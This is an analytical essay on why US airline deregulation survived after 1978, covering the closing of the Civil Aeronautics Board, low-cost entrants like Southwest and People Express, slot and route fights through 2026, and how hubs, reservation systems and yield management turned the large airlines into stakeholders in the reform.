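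The phrase "relating to" covers more than direct control of fares, and airlines later relied on it in court. But the clause protected only airlines that held authority under a part of the federal aviation law that was mostly due to lapse when the Board closed. GAO's *Legislation Needed To Clarify Future Of Consumer Protection And Federal Preemption* (1984) warned that it was unclear whether the ban on state regulation would still apply after that. It was also unclear whether "services" covered ordinary consumer complaints, which states handle under general laws. The 1984 law kept the ban and extended it to any airline with federal authority for "air transportation," but left "services" undefined.

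The ban also made it harder to collect evidence against deregulation. After 1978, no state could run the opposite of the California and Texas experiments and show that regulated fares or guaranteed service worked better.

### Closing the Board

The Board had to report to Congress by the start of 1984 on competition, prices and service to small towns, and say whether the public interest required it to continue. The Board would close a year later unless Congress voted to keep it. Supporters of regulation had been able to rely on congressional inaction for forty years, but now they needed Congress to pass a bill.

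The 1978 Act left Congress with some details to settle. It moved small-town subsidies and international routes to the Department of Transportation, domestic mail rates to the Postal Service, and the review of agreements between airlines to the Justice Department. It did not reassign most of the Board's consumer protection work, which included rules on overbooking, lost baggage and smoking sections. GAO's *Civil Aeronautics Board Should Expand Its Sunset Planning* (1980) warned that in some cases Congress could not simply replace the Board's name with another agency's, because other laws prevented it. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, had no authority to regulate airlines.

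In 1981 the Board and the Department of Transportation each proposed a bill to settle these questions and close the Board early, but Congress passed neither. In June 1984, about six months before the Board was due to close, GAO found the agencies' plans still incomplete and recommended moving all the consumer protection work to Transportation. Congress did so that October. Staff and records moved with the duties. Transportation also received any powers that Congress had not ended or assigned elsewhere, and the job of reviewing agreements, which had been meant for Justice.

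The 1984 bill was a good opportunity to save the Board. Congress was already revising the terms of the Board's closing, and Braniff's failure had given critics of deregulation an example to cite. Congress still closed the Board on schedule. The difficulty of passing a new law cannot explain that decision, since Congress was already passing one.

### Dismantling and layering

Patashnik and Zelizer draw on the political scientists Karen Orren and Stephen Skowronek to distinguish two ways of changing an institution. Dismantling ends an institution that would undermine the reform if it kept operating. Layering puts new rules on top of the old ones, and the two may conflict. Patashnik and Zelizer count the closing of the Board as dismantling and the 1986 tax reform as layering.

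The 1978 Act did both. For its first few years it was mostly layering. The same Board applied new rules to routes and fares, and even the permitted range of fares was based on fares it had approved under the old system. Reform was easier to reverse in these years than it would be later. It probably helped that the Board's members still supported reform, as their proposal to close the Board early suggests.

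The order of the steps also mattered. Patashnik and Zelizer cite a 1976 book in which Herbert Kaufman found that when the government abolishes an agency, its programs usually move to another part of the bureaucracy. That happened to the Board's subsidies and consumer rules. But before they moved, the Board's power over domestic routes had expired in 1981 and its power over domestic fares in 1983. If Congress had closed the Board first and transferred those powers intact, a secretary of transportation could have brought regulation back.

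Accounts of the reform may therefore give too much credit to the Board's closing. Once its powers had expired, even a surviving Board would have needed a new law to set fares again. The closing did remove an agency devoted to airline economics, whose officials might have asked for their powers back and whose hearings gave the industry a regular place to make its case. The Department of Transportation has many other responsibilities, so its officials have less reason to want those powers.

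### What it would take to regulate again

Re-regulation would have been much easier for a Board that had kept its 1938 powers than it has been since 1985.

| | If the Board had kept its 1938 powers | Since 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Three of five members | Both houses of Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each house |
| Legal authority | Already in the law | A new law |
| Staff | Already in place | A new agency, or a new office in an existing one |
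| Fares | An existing formula | A new formula, based on current costs |
| Routes | Existing certificates for each city | A decision about who may fly where |
| Traffic data | Already collected | Still collected |

If the 1978 Act had changed the rules but set no closing date for the Board, three members could have partly reversed deregulation by declaring more fares predatory or accepting more objections to new routes. But they would have needed evidence, and airlines could have challenged them in court.

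New regulators would still have plenty of information about the market. The 1984 law requires the Department of Transportation to keep collecting data on where passengers begin and end their trips and how many travel between any two points, though the department generally can't demand passenger counts for individual domestic flights. Borenstein and Rose note that the government still publishes detailed financial and operating data on each airline, in many cases by route. Working out a fair price from this information would take longer. The Board needed about four years for its last full investigation of fares, even with experienced staff and an industry used to its procedures.

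Congress could make the route decisions easier by letting every airline keep the routes it already flies, as it did in 1938. It has also built a regulator from scratch before, creating the Board's system four years after it put airlines under the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1934. If today's airlines could keep their routes and shut out newcomers, some of them might support the plan. The need for a new law would then protect deregulation less than the table suggests, because the industry could help get one passed.

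### What the Act left in place

The Department of Transportation can still act against unfair and deceptive practices and unfair methods of competition. The Board had used this power to investigate airlines' computer reservation systems and propose a rule against bias in them, and later secretaries of transportation also used it. This power lets the department affect how airlines compete, but the department can't set general fare levels or decide how many airlines may serve a route.

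Airports also remained largely publicly owned. An airline free to fly to any city still needed a gate there and, at the most crowded airports, a slot (permission to take off or land at a particular time). Whoever controlled the gates and slots could keep a new airline out, even without formal power over routes. The government also stayed involved in service to small towns. According to Kansas State University's *Major Provisions of the Airline Deregulation Act*, Congress guaranteed ten years of service to every city on an airline's certificate in 1978.

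No Congress can bind the next, so the members who passed the 1978 Act could close an agency but could not stop their successors from creating another. Patashnik and Zelizer call this a commitment problem, because officeholders may change their minds and people with different preferences will eventually replace them.

### How much this explains

The Act's design explains why airline deregulation was not reversed quietly. After 1985 there was no Board to reverse the policy, and neither the states nor the Department of Transportation could restore control of fares and routes on their own. Supporters of re-regulation had to ask Congress for it openly, whether or not any firm defended the reform.

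The Act's design does less to explain why Congress never agreed to reverse deregulation. Congress itself undermined the 1986 tax reform and repealed the 1988 Medicare drug law, and closing an agency would not have prevented either reversal. Airline deregulation was easier to protect because the body most likely to threaten it was a separate agency that Congress could abolish.

The reform's broad support in 1978 may partly explain why it lasted. Patashnik and Zelizer cite research by Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan, who found that Congress is more likely to amend a law later if many members voted against it, and that laws last better when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. Very few members voted against the 1978 Act, and Democrats controlled both houses and the White House. But the Medicare law had also passed overwhelmingly, so a large majority does not guarantee that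 a law will last.

The need for a new law makes the reform easier to defend. Supporters of re-regulation have to get a bill past committees, both houses and the president, while opponents only have to stop it once. A few determined firms could do that, even if most of the industry stayed neutral. In 1978, though, it was not yet clear which firms would have enough at stake to try.

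## New airlines that could not have existed under the old rules

When Congress passed the 1978 Act, about twenty-three airlines had the Board's authority to fly jets on regulated routes. They were the eleven trunk airlines and a dozen smaller ones, including those based in Alaska and Hawaii. By 1984 another forty-seven had joined them, according to Borenstein and Rose. Between 1984 and 1987, forty-eight airlines disappeared through mergers or closure.

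| Date | Airlines | Who is in the count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 23 | Trunk, local service, Alaskan and Hawaiian airlines | Borenstein and Rose |
| 1984 | Up to 70 | The same 23 and 47 newcomers, less any that had already closed | Borenstein and Rose |
| 1990 | 7 | Only the survivors among airlines that began interstate service by 1984 | Borenstein and Rose |
| 1992 | 9 | Major airlines only, three of them bankrupt | Bailey |

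Bailey (1992), in the magazine Regulation, suggested that deregulation might not be the main cause of the closures, because new industries often attract many firms and then lose most of them once a standard product emerges. The United States, for example, had about ten typewriter makers in 1893, more than thirty by 1896, and only a handful two decades after one design became dominant. But airlines kept failing after the industry settled down. Borenstein and Rose count eighteen independent airlines that entered between 1993 and 1995, only two of which were still flying in 2012.

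The 1978 Act created many firms that depended on it, but most did not last long enough to do much to defend it. Two of these firms, Southwest and People Express, turned out very differently.

### Southwest

In 1967, Southwest's founders planned an airline to connect Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. Because it would stay inside Texas, it needed permission only from the state. Braniff and two other airlines sued to stop it, and Southwest spent more than three years in court before its first flight in June 1971. Reformers in Washington later cited its $15 and $25 fares as evidence for deregulation.

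In 1977 Southwest carried 0.3 percent of domestic traffic, by Bailey's figures. The 1978 Act allowed it to fly outside Texas. It began flying from Houston to New Orleans in January 1979 and expanded steadily, carrying 1.5 percent of traffic in 1984 and 2.8 percent in January 1992. By 2011 it was one of six airlines that each had at least 5 percent of the domestic market, and the only one of them that had never gone bankrupt.

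These shares give a rough estimate of D, Southwest's dependence on the reform. If Southwest's value was proportional to its traffic, and it would have kept its 1977 share if confined to Texas, its D in 1992 was (2.8 − 0.3) / 2.8, or about 0.89. The true figure was probably somewhat lower, because Southwest could also have grown within Texas.

### People Express

People Express did not exist before deregulation. Donald Burr, a former president of Texas International Airlines, started it in 1981 at Newark, one of the airports Kahn's Board had picked for open entry. It flew used Boeing 737s, charged passengers for coffee and checked bags, and sold many tickets on board. Its employees were not unionized, owned shares in the company, and each did several jobs. By 1984 it had 2.5 percent of domestic traffic, more than Southwest had reached after thirteen years of flying.

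The larger airlines then learned to match its fares without cutting all of their own. Borenstein and Rose describe how these airlines attached conditions to cheap tickets, such as buying in advance or staying over a Saturday night, that vacationers could meet but most business travelers could not. In January 1985 American used such tickets to match the fares of newcomers like People Express. American could fill otherwise empty seats and still charge business travelers full fare, whereas People Express sold nearly every seat cheaply and needed very full planes to cover its costs.

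Burr also expanded too fast. In 1985 People Express bought Frontier, a Denver airline with unionized staff and higher costs (today's Frontier is a later company with the same name). People Express ran short of cash within a year, its owners sold it to Continental's parent company, and Continental absorbed it in 1987. People Express could exist only because airlines were free to enter any route, but that freedom, along with free pricing, also let larger rivals undercut it wherever it flew, and the competition helped ruin it.

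### Where the low costs came from

A low-cost carrier is an airline that competes mainly on fares and has much lower costs per seat-mile than the established airlines. It usually saves money in several ways at once.

A new airline's most obvious advantage is lower labor costs, because it has no long-serving employees at the top of the pay scale and no work rules left over from the regulated years. This advantage shrinks as its staff gain seniority.

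Airlines also save money by keeping aircraft in the air. If a plane costs $12,000 a day to own and makes six flights, each flight has to cover $2,000. If the crew can unload and reload it quickly enough for it to make eight flights, each has to cover only $1,500. Southwest became known for getting its planes away from the gate ten minutes after they arrived.

Flying a single type of aircraft helps too, because any of the airline's pilots can fly any of its planes, its mechanics need one set of skills, and it stocks one set of spare parts. On point-to-point routes, which carry people directly between two cities, an airline doesn't have to hold planes for connecting passengers or move their bags between flights.

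Borenstein and Rose found that the gap in cost per seat-mile widens when they adjust for distance, because most low-cost carriers fly shorter routes, which cost more per mile. They call the carriers' high failure rate puzzling given this advantage. The case of People Express suggests that such carriers fail partly because low costs give an airline little protection if its rivals can match its fares on only the seats they choose.

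### What happens to fares when they arrive

Borenstein and Rose cite several studies and conclude that a low-cost competitor substantially lowers the average fare on a route. In one of those studies, published in 2001, the economist Steven Morrison estimated that competition from Southwest saved passengers $12.9 billion in 1998. Southwest's own passengers saved $3.4 billion of that. The other $9.5 billion came from lower fares on other airlines, including on nearby routes and routes Southwest might have entered.

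But low-cost carriers look for routes with high fares and growing demand, so fares on the routes they enter might have fallen anyway. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson partly addressed this problem in 2008 by studying routes where Southwest served both airports but did not yet fly between them. Established airlines could see that Southwest was likely to connect the two, and they cut fares before it did. More than half of Southwest's total effect on their fares came before its first flight on the route.

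Spirit Airlines, which began offering very low fares with extra fees in the late 2000s, had a similar effect. The Justice Department cited both companies' internal estimates when it sued in 2023 to block JetBlue from buying Spirit. Spirit had estimated that average fares fell by 17 percent when it entered a route, and JetBlue had estimated that they rose by 30 percent when Spirit left. The government chose these estimates to support its case, but neither company had an obvious reason to exaggerate when it made them.

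### How much would such an airline lose?

This example uses invented but fairly realistic numbers. Every flight is 1,000 miles long. A low-cost carrier spends 8 cents per seat-mile, or $80 per seat, whether or not the seat is filled. Its established rivals spend $110 per seat. If regulators brought back the Board's formula, which assumed a load factor of 55 percent, the standard fare would be $110 / 0.55, or $200.

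| | Free pricing, open routes | Standard fare, most routes lost | Standard fare, all routes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare | $110 | $200 | $200 |
| Seats filled | 80% | 45% | 45% |
| Revenue per seat flown | $88 | $90 | $90 |
| Cost per seat flown | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| Profit per seat flown | $8 | $10 | $10 |
| Seats flown in a year | 20 million | 2 million | 20 million |
| Yearly profit | $160 million | $20 million | $200 million |
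| D | | 0.88 | −0.25 |

In the middle column, the airline keeps only a tenth of its flights, as Southwest might have if it had been limited to flying within Texas again. If its value is proportional to its yearly profit, D is (160 − 20) / 160, or about 0.88. Almost all the loss comes from the closed routes. The standard fare alone slightly raises the profit on each seat, because regulators set it to cover the costs of less efficient competitors.

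The last column counts against the idea that new airlines will defend deregulation. If Congress let every airline keep its existing routes, as it did in 1938, this airline would gain from repeal. But with no price advantage, it might lose passengers to rivals with more flights, and it would lose money if it filled fewer than 40 percent of its seats. It would also give up any hope of growing into new cities, which may be most of what investors are paying for in a young airline. Even so, a low-cost carrier has more reason to fight over access to routes than over free pricing, and more reason to fight when it is small than when it already has the routes it wants.

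### The Wright Amendment

Southwest soon had to fight over routes. It flew from Love Field, close to central Dallas, and had won in court the right to stay there when the other airlines moved to the new Dallas–Fort Worth airport in 1974. Once the 1978 Act let Southwest fly anywhere, the new airport faced a competitor with low fares and a better location. In February 1980, sixteen months after the Act, a provision sponsored by Jim Wright, the House majority leader, who represented Fort Worth, became law. It limited flights in large aircraft from Love Field to Texas and the four states that border it.

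Under the Wright Amendment, Southwest could not even sell a through ticket to a more distant city. A passenger from Dallas to Los Angeles had to buy two tickets, get off partway, collect any bags and check in again. The law brought back government control of routes at one airport, and it hurt the airline that had perhaps gained the most from deregulation.

Southwest put up with this for more than twenty years, calling itself neutral while it grew elsewhere. In November 2004 it began a public campaign for repeal under the slogan "Wright Is Wrong." American Airlines, which had its main base at the larger airport, opposed repeal, as did the airport. In 2006 the two airlines, the two cities and the airport agreed on a compromise, which Congress put into law. Southwest could immediately sell through tickets, and the limits on domestic destinations ended in October 2014.

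But the compromise also capped Love Field at twenty gates, and Southwest controlled sixteen of them. Southwest had campaigned for open routes in terms familiar to supporters of the 1978 Act, then accepted a limit that kept most of its possible competitors out of the airport. The campaign opened routes for passengers in Dallas, but Southwest seems to have supported open competition largely when it served its own interest.

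### A trade association for small airlines

Other low-cost carriers had worked for years through the National Air Carrier Association, which represented a mixed group of smaller airlines. TravelPulse's *Breeze Airways Joins National Air Carrier Association* lists Allegiant, Avelo, Frontier, Spirit and Sun Country among the association's members. According to Eckert Seamans' *Low-Cost and Ultra Low-Cost Carriers Create New Trade Association*, those five formed a new lobbying group, the Association of Value Airlines, in June 2025. Southwest and JetBlue did not join; both belonged to Airlines for America, the association of the large carriers.

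The new group planned to work on rising costs, outdated regulations, access to airports and gates, and air traffic control, according to AirlineGeeks' *Low-Cost Airlines Form New Lobbying Group*. It complained that competition was "increasingly constrained" but did not list defending deregulation among its issues, perhaps because its members saw no immediate threat to the law.

The association made its largest request less than a year later, in April 2026, when it asked for $2.5 billion in federal aid. Jet fuel prices had nearly doubled since late February because of the war in Iran. Under the plan described in AirlineGeeks' *Airline Trade Group Asks for $2.5 Billion ‘Liquidity Pool’* (2026), the airlines might give the government warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. The $2.5 billion is the association's estimate of how much more its members would spend on fuel than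 they had forecast if the price stayed above $4 a gallon, according to Reuters' *Budget Airlines Pitch Govt Assistance on $2.5 Billion Relief Plan* (2026). During the pandemic, the Treasury took warrants in return for part of a $54 billion program and later sold them for only $556.7 million.

The association's argument was about competition. Its director, Jonathon Freye, told CNN that low-cost carriers could not pass on the cost of fuel because their customers were sensitive to price. *Spirit isn’t the only small airline seeking a bailout* (Isidore, 2026) reported that United's passengers were already paying 20 percent more per mile than a year earlier, and that large airlines offered cheap "basic economy" seats partly because small ones forced them to. If the small airlines failed, fares on the large ones would probably rise too, so passengers who never flew on Frontier had some interest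 in its survival.

The association also asked Congress to suspend the 7.5 percent federal ticket tax. The airlines estimated that this would cover about a third of the extra fuel cost. The large airlines opposed the aid. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said that well-run airlines were still solidly profitable. Airlines for America argued that a rescue would punish companies that had already made hard decisions, according to The Western Journal's *Airlines Seek Federal Bailouts Following Spirit Airlines Shutdown as Fuel Prices Rise*. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, told reporters he didn't have the money. He later called the government a lender of last resort and suggested that the airlines seeking aid had seen an opportunity in the separate talks over a $500 million rescue of Spirit.

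### Fights over slots

Newcomers still needed takeoff and landing slots at LaGuardia and Kennedy in New York and Reagan National in Washington, where airlines that hold slots generally keep them. Low-cost carriers have asked for changes for years. Frontier, Allegiant, Spirit, Alaska and Virgin America once jointly asked regulators for easier entry to the New York airports, according to FlyerTalk's *Discount Airlines Urge the DOT to Give Them Access to NYC Airports*.

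They have had some success when large airlines needed the government's permission for something else. After US Airways agreed to hand most of its LaGuardia slots to Delta, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made the two airlines sell some slots to small competitors, and JetBlue and WestJet won them. View from the Wing's *Bankrupt Spirit Wants $87 Million For LaGuardia Flight Slots*, a post on an airline blog, describes this deal and similar ones. The FAA has also helped the airlines that already hold slots. At their association's request, it has let them leave some New York slots unused through October 2027 without losing them. View from the Wing's *FAA Lets Airlines Keep New York Airport Slots Without Flying* criticizes this decision for blocking competition.

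Low-cost carriers did worse at Reagan National in 2024. Congress had created ten new slots there, enough for five daily round trips to distant cities, partly to increase competition. The Department of Transportation gave them to American, Delta, United, Alaska and Southwest. AirlineGeeks' *Airlines Cry Foul After DOT Denies Reagan National Slots* (2024) reported that JetBlue and Frontier accused the department of favoritism. Frontier took the department to court, and a brief by Spirit Airlines (2025) shows that Spirit tried to join the case on Frontier's side while Alaska joined on the department's. The newcomers were contesting slots held by several airlines, including Southwest, which had itself needed the courts to let it start flying.

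Spirit's slots became available when it stopped flying on 2 May 2026. It held twenty-two at LaGuardia, where Frontier had only ten. Low-cost carriers asked the FAA to make it easier for them to get the slots, according to ch-aviation's *LCCs ask US FAA to facilitate access to ex-Spirit slots*. FAA head Bryan Bedford said he would support transferring them to a low-fare airline and would otherwise prefer to retire them to reduce congestion, ch-aviation reported.

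JetBlue won Spirit's LaGuardia slots at auction in July with a bid of $58.5 million, $1 million more than Frontier's (Vasile, 2026, *FAA Tentatively Approves JetBlue’s Acquisition of Spirit Slots at LaGuardia*). JetBlue had promised Frontier the same slots during its earlier attempt to buy Spirit (Travel Weekly, *Frontier will get Spirit's LaGuardia slots if JetBlue merger happens*). The creditors had valued the slots at about $87 million. If that estimate was sound, Bedford's preference may have saved JetBlue up to $28.5 million at the creditors' expense, by discouraging the largest airlines from bidding.

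The FAA approved the sale in October, on condition that JetBlue not lease or trade the slots until after April 2028. In its decision, *Petition for Exemption of the Terms of the Order Limiting Scheduled Operations* (2026), the agency reasoned that giving slots to airlines with little access to crowded markets lowers fares and limits the pricing power of large carriers. It cited goals that Congress wrote into aviation law in 1978, including reliance on competition, the entry of new airlines and the strengthening of small ones.

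View from the Wing's *FAA Wants To Centrally Plan Airline Competition* objects that the 1978 Act was meant to stop regulators from choosing which kind of airline may have a slot. It favors congestion pricing, under which any airline could use the runway if it paid enough. But the government was already rationing scarce slots, so an open auction might have given them to whichever large airline gained most from keeping competitors out. Both sides can cite the 1978 Act, which directed regulators to rely on the market and also to encourage small airlines.

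### Did they defend deregulation?

Low-cost carriers have mostly lobbied for specific benefits for themselves: an airport without route limits, slots, a tax holiday, federal money. Some of these would also widen competition. Repealing the Wright Amendment and opening slots to newcomers both extended the 1978 Act to places it had not reached. The $2.5 billion request had little to do with open entry. It would have used public money to protect certain airlines from rising costs, somewhat as the Board once steered profitable routes to weak airlines.

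This record can't show what low-cost carriers would do if Congress seriously considered closing routes again, because a firm has no reason to spend money defending a law that nobody is about to repeal. The lobbying does show that they can organize, know the relevant committees and officials, and have learned to present their own survival as a benefit to every passenger, all of which would be useful in a fight over re-regulation. They might also offer to accept new rules in exchange for money or protected routes, especially if they were close to failing.

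Pinkerton (2025), testifying for Airlines for America at a Senate hearing in September 2025, credited deregulation with creating "a diversity of business models" among airlines. Airlines for America, then called the Air Transport Association, had disputed the reformers' fare comparisons in the 1970s. Allegiant's chief executive, Anderson (2025), stressed in written answers that 75 percent of the airline's routes had no other nonstop service. That is a good argument for Allegiant in particular, and a senator from a small state could use it to support either open entry or a subsidy.

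### Weaker finances, fewer defenders

The low-cost carriers also have much less money than the airlines they compete with. The figures below come from the airlines' annual reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission for 2024, well before fuel prices rose.

| Airline | Revenue (billions) | Net profit or loss (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | $61.6 | $3.5 |
| United | $57.1 | $3.1 |
| American | $54.2 | $0.8 |
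| Southwest | $27.5 | $0.5 |
| JetBlue | $9.3 | −$0.8 |
| Spirit | $4.9 | −$1.2 |
| Frontier | $3.8 | $0.1 |
| Allegiant | $2.5 | −$0.2 |
| Sun Country | $1.1 | $0.1 |

The four largest airlines together earned about $7.9 billion, while the five smaller ones lost about $2.1 billion. Part of that loss came from Allegiant writing down the value of a resort it owned in Florida. Sun Country and Frontier made small profits, so the low-cost model had not failed everywhere. But Spirit and JetBlue had each lost money every year since 2020, and JetBlue lost another $247 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Airways' *What JetBlue Could Actually Do With 22 More LaGuardia Slots*. JetBlue has also been moving toward premium seats and services, so the FAA may have given Spirit's slots to an airline that will compete less on price than Spirit did.

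These airlines organized, as Mancur Olson's theory predicts. But being few and dependent on deregulation does not help them much if they are nearly out of cash. Frontier, Allegiant and Sun Country together had less than 4 percent of the revenue of the four largest airlines. Southwest has the money, but it already flies nationwide. If Congress let airlines keep their present routes, Southwest might lose little from re-regulation. Its D is probably far below its 1992 value of roughly 0.89.

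Around 1990, only seven of the early newcomers were left and three of the nine major airlines were bankrupt, but Congress still did not bring back control of fares and routes. This suggests that deregulation did not depend mainly on the airlines it created. The newcomers may have mattered in the first few years, when there were dozens of them and the Board had not yet closed. If firms protected the law after that, they must have included some of the large airlines that had opposed it in 1978.

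## How the established airlines came to defend a law most had opposed

In the mid-1970s, most large airlines told Congress that deregulation would damage the industry. *Organizing Markets*, a sociology dissertation (Avent-Holt 2012), classified the testimony of 313 witnesses at seven congressional hearings between 1971 and 1978. No established airline argued for replacing regulation with more competition until United did in 1977.

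The positions below come from that study; from *Who stands where?* (1977), an article with excerpts from that spring's Senate testimony; and from *Competition in the Airlines* (1977), a debate by Kennedy, Casey and colleagues.

| Airline | Position | Speaker | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United | Against in 1975, in favor by 1977 | Andrew De Voursney (1975) | Avent-Holt |
| American | Against: airlines need price regulation to protect their investments | Albert Casey (1977) | Kennedy and colleagues |
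| Delta | Against: the demand for change came from academics | R. S. Mauer (1977) | Avent-Holt |
| TWA | Wanted a delay, with fares free to move 15 percent a year in the meantime | C. E. Meyer (1977) | *Who stands where?* |
| Eastern | Against: airlines are close to a public utility | Frank Borman (1976) | Avent-Holt |
| Continental | Against in 1976: open entry leads to monopoly | Robert Six (1976) | Avent-Holt |
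| Braniff | Against: the bills were an "experiment" | Harding Lawrence (1977) | Avent-Holt |
| National | Against: the law was "sound" | L. B. Maytag (1977) | *Who stands where?* |
| Western | Against: keep the law and administer it properly | Arthur Kelly (1977) | *Who stands where?* |

They all argued that open entry would start price wars, which would drain profits until a few survivors could charge what they liked. But their fears differed. Casey worried about lenders. He said American needed $2.5 billion over eight years for new aircraft, plus $1.4 billion to meet noise rules, and that the big insurance companies would not lend while the rules were uncertain. When someone asked whether American would survive deregulation, he answered, "You can bet your life we will," and said it would go after Allegheny first. Edwin Colodny, who ran Allegheny, said Casey was joking but had a point. He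 wanted Congress to bar American, United, Delta and Northwest from new routes for at least five years.

### Why United broke ranks

United changed its position in September 1976, according to FEE, a free-market foundation. It blamed the Board for its instability and said it did not fear deregulation. FEE calls the reasons for the change uncertain, but United's size probably played a part. The Board favored weak airlines, so the largest one had little to hope for from it. The Heritage Foundation put United's market share at 19.9 percent in January 1978, well ahead of American's 14.2 percent.

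United's strength alone does not explain its decision, because American, Delta and Northwest were also strong and did not follow. The bill did not favor United either. The 1977 Senate version limited how many of the mid-sized and local airlines' routes competitors could enter, but gave the five largest airlines, including United, no such protection.

FEE also reports that Continental and the smaller Airwest had joined United in supporting deregulation by June 1977. Avent-Holt, however, writes that United remained the only established airline in favor. He quotes a 1978 exchange in which a lawyer for Continental was still warning of ruinous competition, and Alfred Kahn asked whether the public interest required him to protect Continental if every other airline would "feast" on it. Continental seems to have had doubts even if it did change sides.

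### Hubs

Under the Board, an airline's network grew out of decades of separate route awards. Borenstein and Rose note that these networks did not necessarily keep costs low or profits high, and that airlines could not easily redesign them when travel patterns changed. Once they could choose their routes, the large airlines built hubs, where many flights arrive at about the same time, passengers change planes, and the flights leave again.

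A hub with routes to n cities connects n(n + 1)/2 pairs of cities, counting the hub itself. With 20 routes, that is 210 pairs. Each added city connects to every city already in the network, so the last few routes are worth more than they appear on their own.

American moved its headquarters to Dallas–Fort Worth and directed 79 percent of its traffic there, according to Bailey. Building a hub meant long commitments to one airport. In 1977, American's board had objected to a single twenty-year lease worth $46 million because nobody knew if the airline would still serve that city after deregulation. Hubs also kept planes and crews waiting on the ground for connecting passengers, but they helped airlines fill more seats. Bailey reports that load factors rose from the low to mid-fifties before deregulation to the low to mid-sixties in 1992. One airline often had 70 percent or more of the flights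 at a hub and could charge somewhat higher fares there.

If regulators took away 5 of the 20 routes in the example, the hub would connect only 120 pairs of cities. Losing a quarter of its routes would therefore cut the number of city pairs the airline connects by 43 percent. If Congress instead let airlines keep their existing routes, the hub would survive and the law would protect it from newcomers. The airline would lose only the freedom to add cities or move the hub later, which matters less once the hub is finished.

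### Reservation systems

American and United also owned the computer systems that travel agents used for booking flights. American finished the first version of its system, Sabre, in the 1960s for about $40 million and kept investing in it. In 1976, fewer than 150 travel agencies had Sabre terminals. By 1992, more than 40 percent of agents used Sabre and nearly 25 percent used United's system, Apollo.

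The airlines that owned computer reservation systems collected fees when travel agents booked seats on other airlines. They also listed their own flights first, until the Civil Aeronautics Board restricted the practice in 1984. Robert Crandall, who ran American from the early 1980s, told Congress that this preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system. The owners could also offer agents higher commissions for booking enough passengers on their flights.

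Reservation systems would probably have lost less value than hubs under renewed regulation. Travel agents would still have needed to book flights, and if every airline charged the same fare, the order of flights on the screen might have mattered even more. Antitrust law was a greater danger to the airlines that owned the systems than renewed regulation was. *After Airline Deregulation and Alfred E. Kahn* (Rose 2012) quotes Kahn's complaint that the government never pressed airlines to sell them. American gave up Sabre in 2000, so owning the system can't explain what American wants today.

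### Fares that change with demand

Yield management means changing the price and number of cheap seats on each flight as bookings come in. Suppose a flight has 100 seats, and 30 business travelers would pay up to $300 while 60 vacationers would pay up to $100. An airline that can charge the two groups separately collects (30 × $300) + (60 × $100), or $15,000. With a single fare it can collect at most $9,000, either by charging $300 and carrying 30 people or by charging $100 and carrying 90.

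American already had a version of this in 1977, a "super-saver" fare with many conditions. Senator Kennedy joked in the published debate that a passenger had to "wear a green tie" to get it. American later had about 540,000 published fares, and Bailey cites an estimate of 80,000 fare changes a day across the industry. Making so many changes took expensive software and years of booking records. Barry Smith, John Leimkuhler and Ross Darrow, analysts who worked on American's system, estimated in 1992 that it had brought in $1.4 billion over three years.

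Fare regulation would threaten this income more directly than any other. Even a regulator that liked discounts, as the Board usually had not, could not review 80,000 fare changes a day. It would have to allow airlines a wide range of fares or make them give up most of the system.

### Loyalty programs

American introduced its frequent-flier program in 1981, and all the airlines had one within five years. A traveler typically earned a free ticket after 20,000 miles. A free seat cost the airline little if it would otherwise have been empty. The programs favored airlines with large hubs, because people collected miles with whichever airline had the most flights from home.

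Airlines later sold miles to banks, which gave them to credit card customers. In June 2020, with few people flying, United borrowed against its frequent-flyer program and valued it at about $22 billion, more than the whole company's stock market value.

The Board might have treated a free ticket as another discount and refused it. Banning such rewards would destroy much of the programs' value, but allowing them could make the programs more valuable, because airlines that could not compete on fares would have another way to attract customers.

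American's stock market value trebled between 1976 and 1983, according to Bailey. If repeal had returned the airline to its 1976 value, its dependence on the reform, D, would have been (3 − 1) / 3, or about 0.67. The true figure was probably much lower, because stock prices in general rose over those years and American would have kept some of its new value if it could have kept its routes. Still, American had much more to lose from repeal than Casey could have known in 1977.

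### Lower wages through bankruptcy

In 1983 Continental filed for bankruptcy, canceled its union contracts, and resumed flying within days, paying workers much less. Congress made it harder to cancel contracts this way the next year, but US Airways, United, Delta and Northwest all used bankruptcy to cut labor costs in the 2000s, and American did so after 2011. These cuts were a kind of investment for the airlines, which went through strikes and lawsuits to get them, and whose shareholders usually lost their entire stake.

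The Board's formula based fares on industry-wide costs, so once most airlines had cut wages, much of the saving would have gone to passengers. An airline would have kept only the amount by which its own costs were below the average. Regulation also gave airlines less reason to resist union demands, because fares would rise if wages rose across the industry.

Avent-Holt argues that airlines and their unions opposed deregulation together because they shared the extra income that regulation produced. Once airlines had to compete on price, they tried to recover that income from their workers. An airline that asked Congress to restore the old system would have needed support from the unions it had just fought.

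### What would they have asked for?

The established airlines had also lost the common position they held in 1977. A high-cost airline would want regulators to set fares high enough to cover its costs, while a low-cost carrier would want to keep undercutting it. Airlines with hubs would want to protect their connecting routes from airlines that flew directly between cities and would want access to those routes. Even after fares were deregulated, airlines that owned reservation systems disagreed with those that had to pay to appear in them.

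Rose reports that the established airlines still had higher costs than the low-cost carriers more than thirty years after deregulation. The low-cost carriers' share of passenger-miles nearly tripled between 1990 and 2010, to roughly 30 percent, and more than 60 percent of passengers flew between airports where at least one of them competed.

The established airlines would also have disagreed about which routes to restore. Bailey writes that Harding Lawrence expanded Braniff so quickly in 1978 because he believed deregulation would be reversed and Braniff would keep its new routes. If Congress had brought back route control in 1980, Braniff would have wanted each airline to keep the routes it held that year, while an airline that had expanded more cautiously would have preferred a return to the routes of 1977. Braniff's expansion also shows that an airline could invest heavily under the 1978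 Act and still hope for its repeal.

### From eleven trunk airlines to four large ones

The trunk airlines first tried to compete mainly on long routes. Bailey calls this "a financial fiasco," because passengers preferred to stay with the local airline that had brought them to the hub. The trunk airlines then began buying the smaller airlines that fed passengers into their networks. TWA bought Ozark, which shared its St. Louis hub, and Northwest bought Republic, which shared its Minneapolis hub.

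Kahn blamed the government for failing to stop "a single merger." The airlines had some influence over who made those decisions. Avent-Holt reports that they successfully lobbied for the Department of Transportation, rather than the Justice Department, to take over the Board's antitrust authority in 1985, which extended their antitrust immunity until 1989. The industry kept a useful part of the old system while adapting to the new one.

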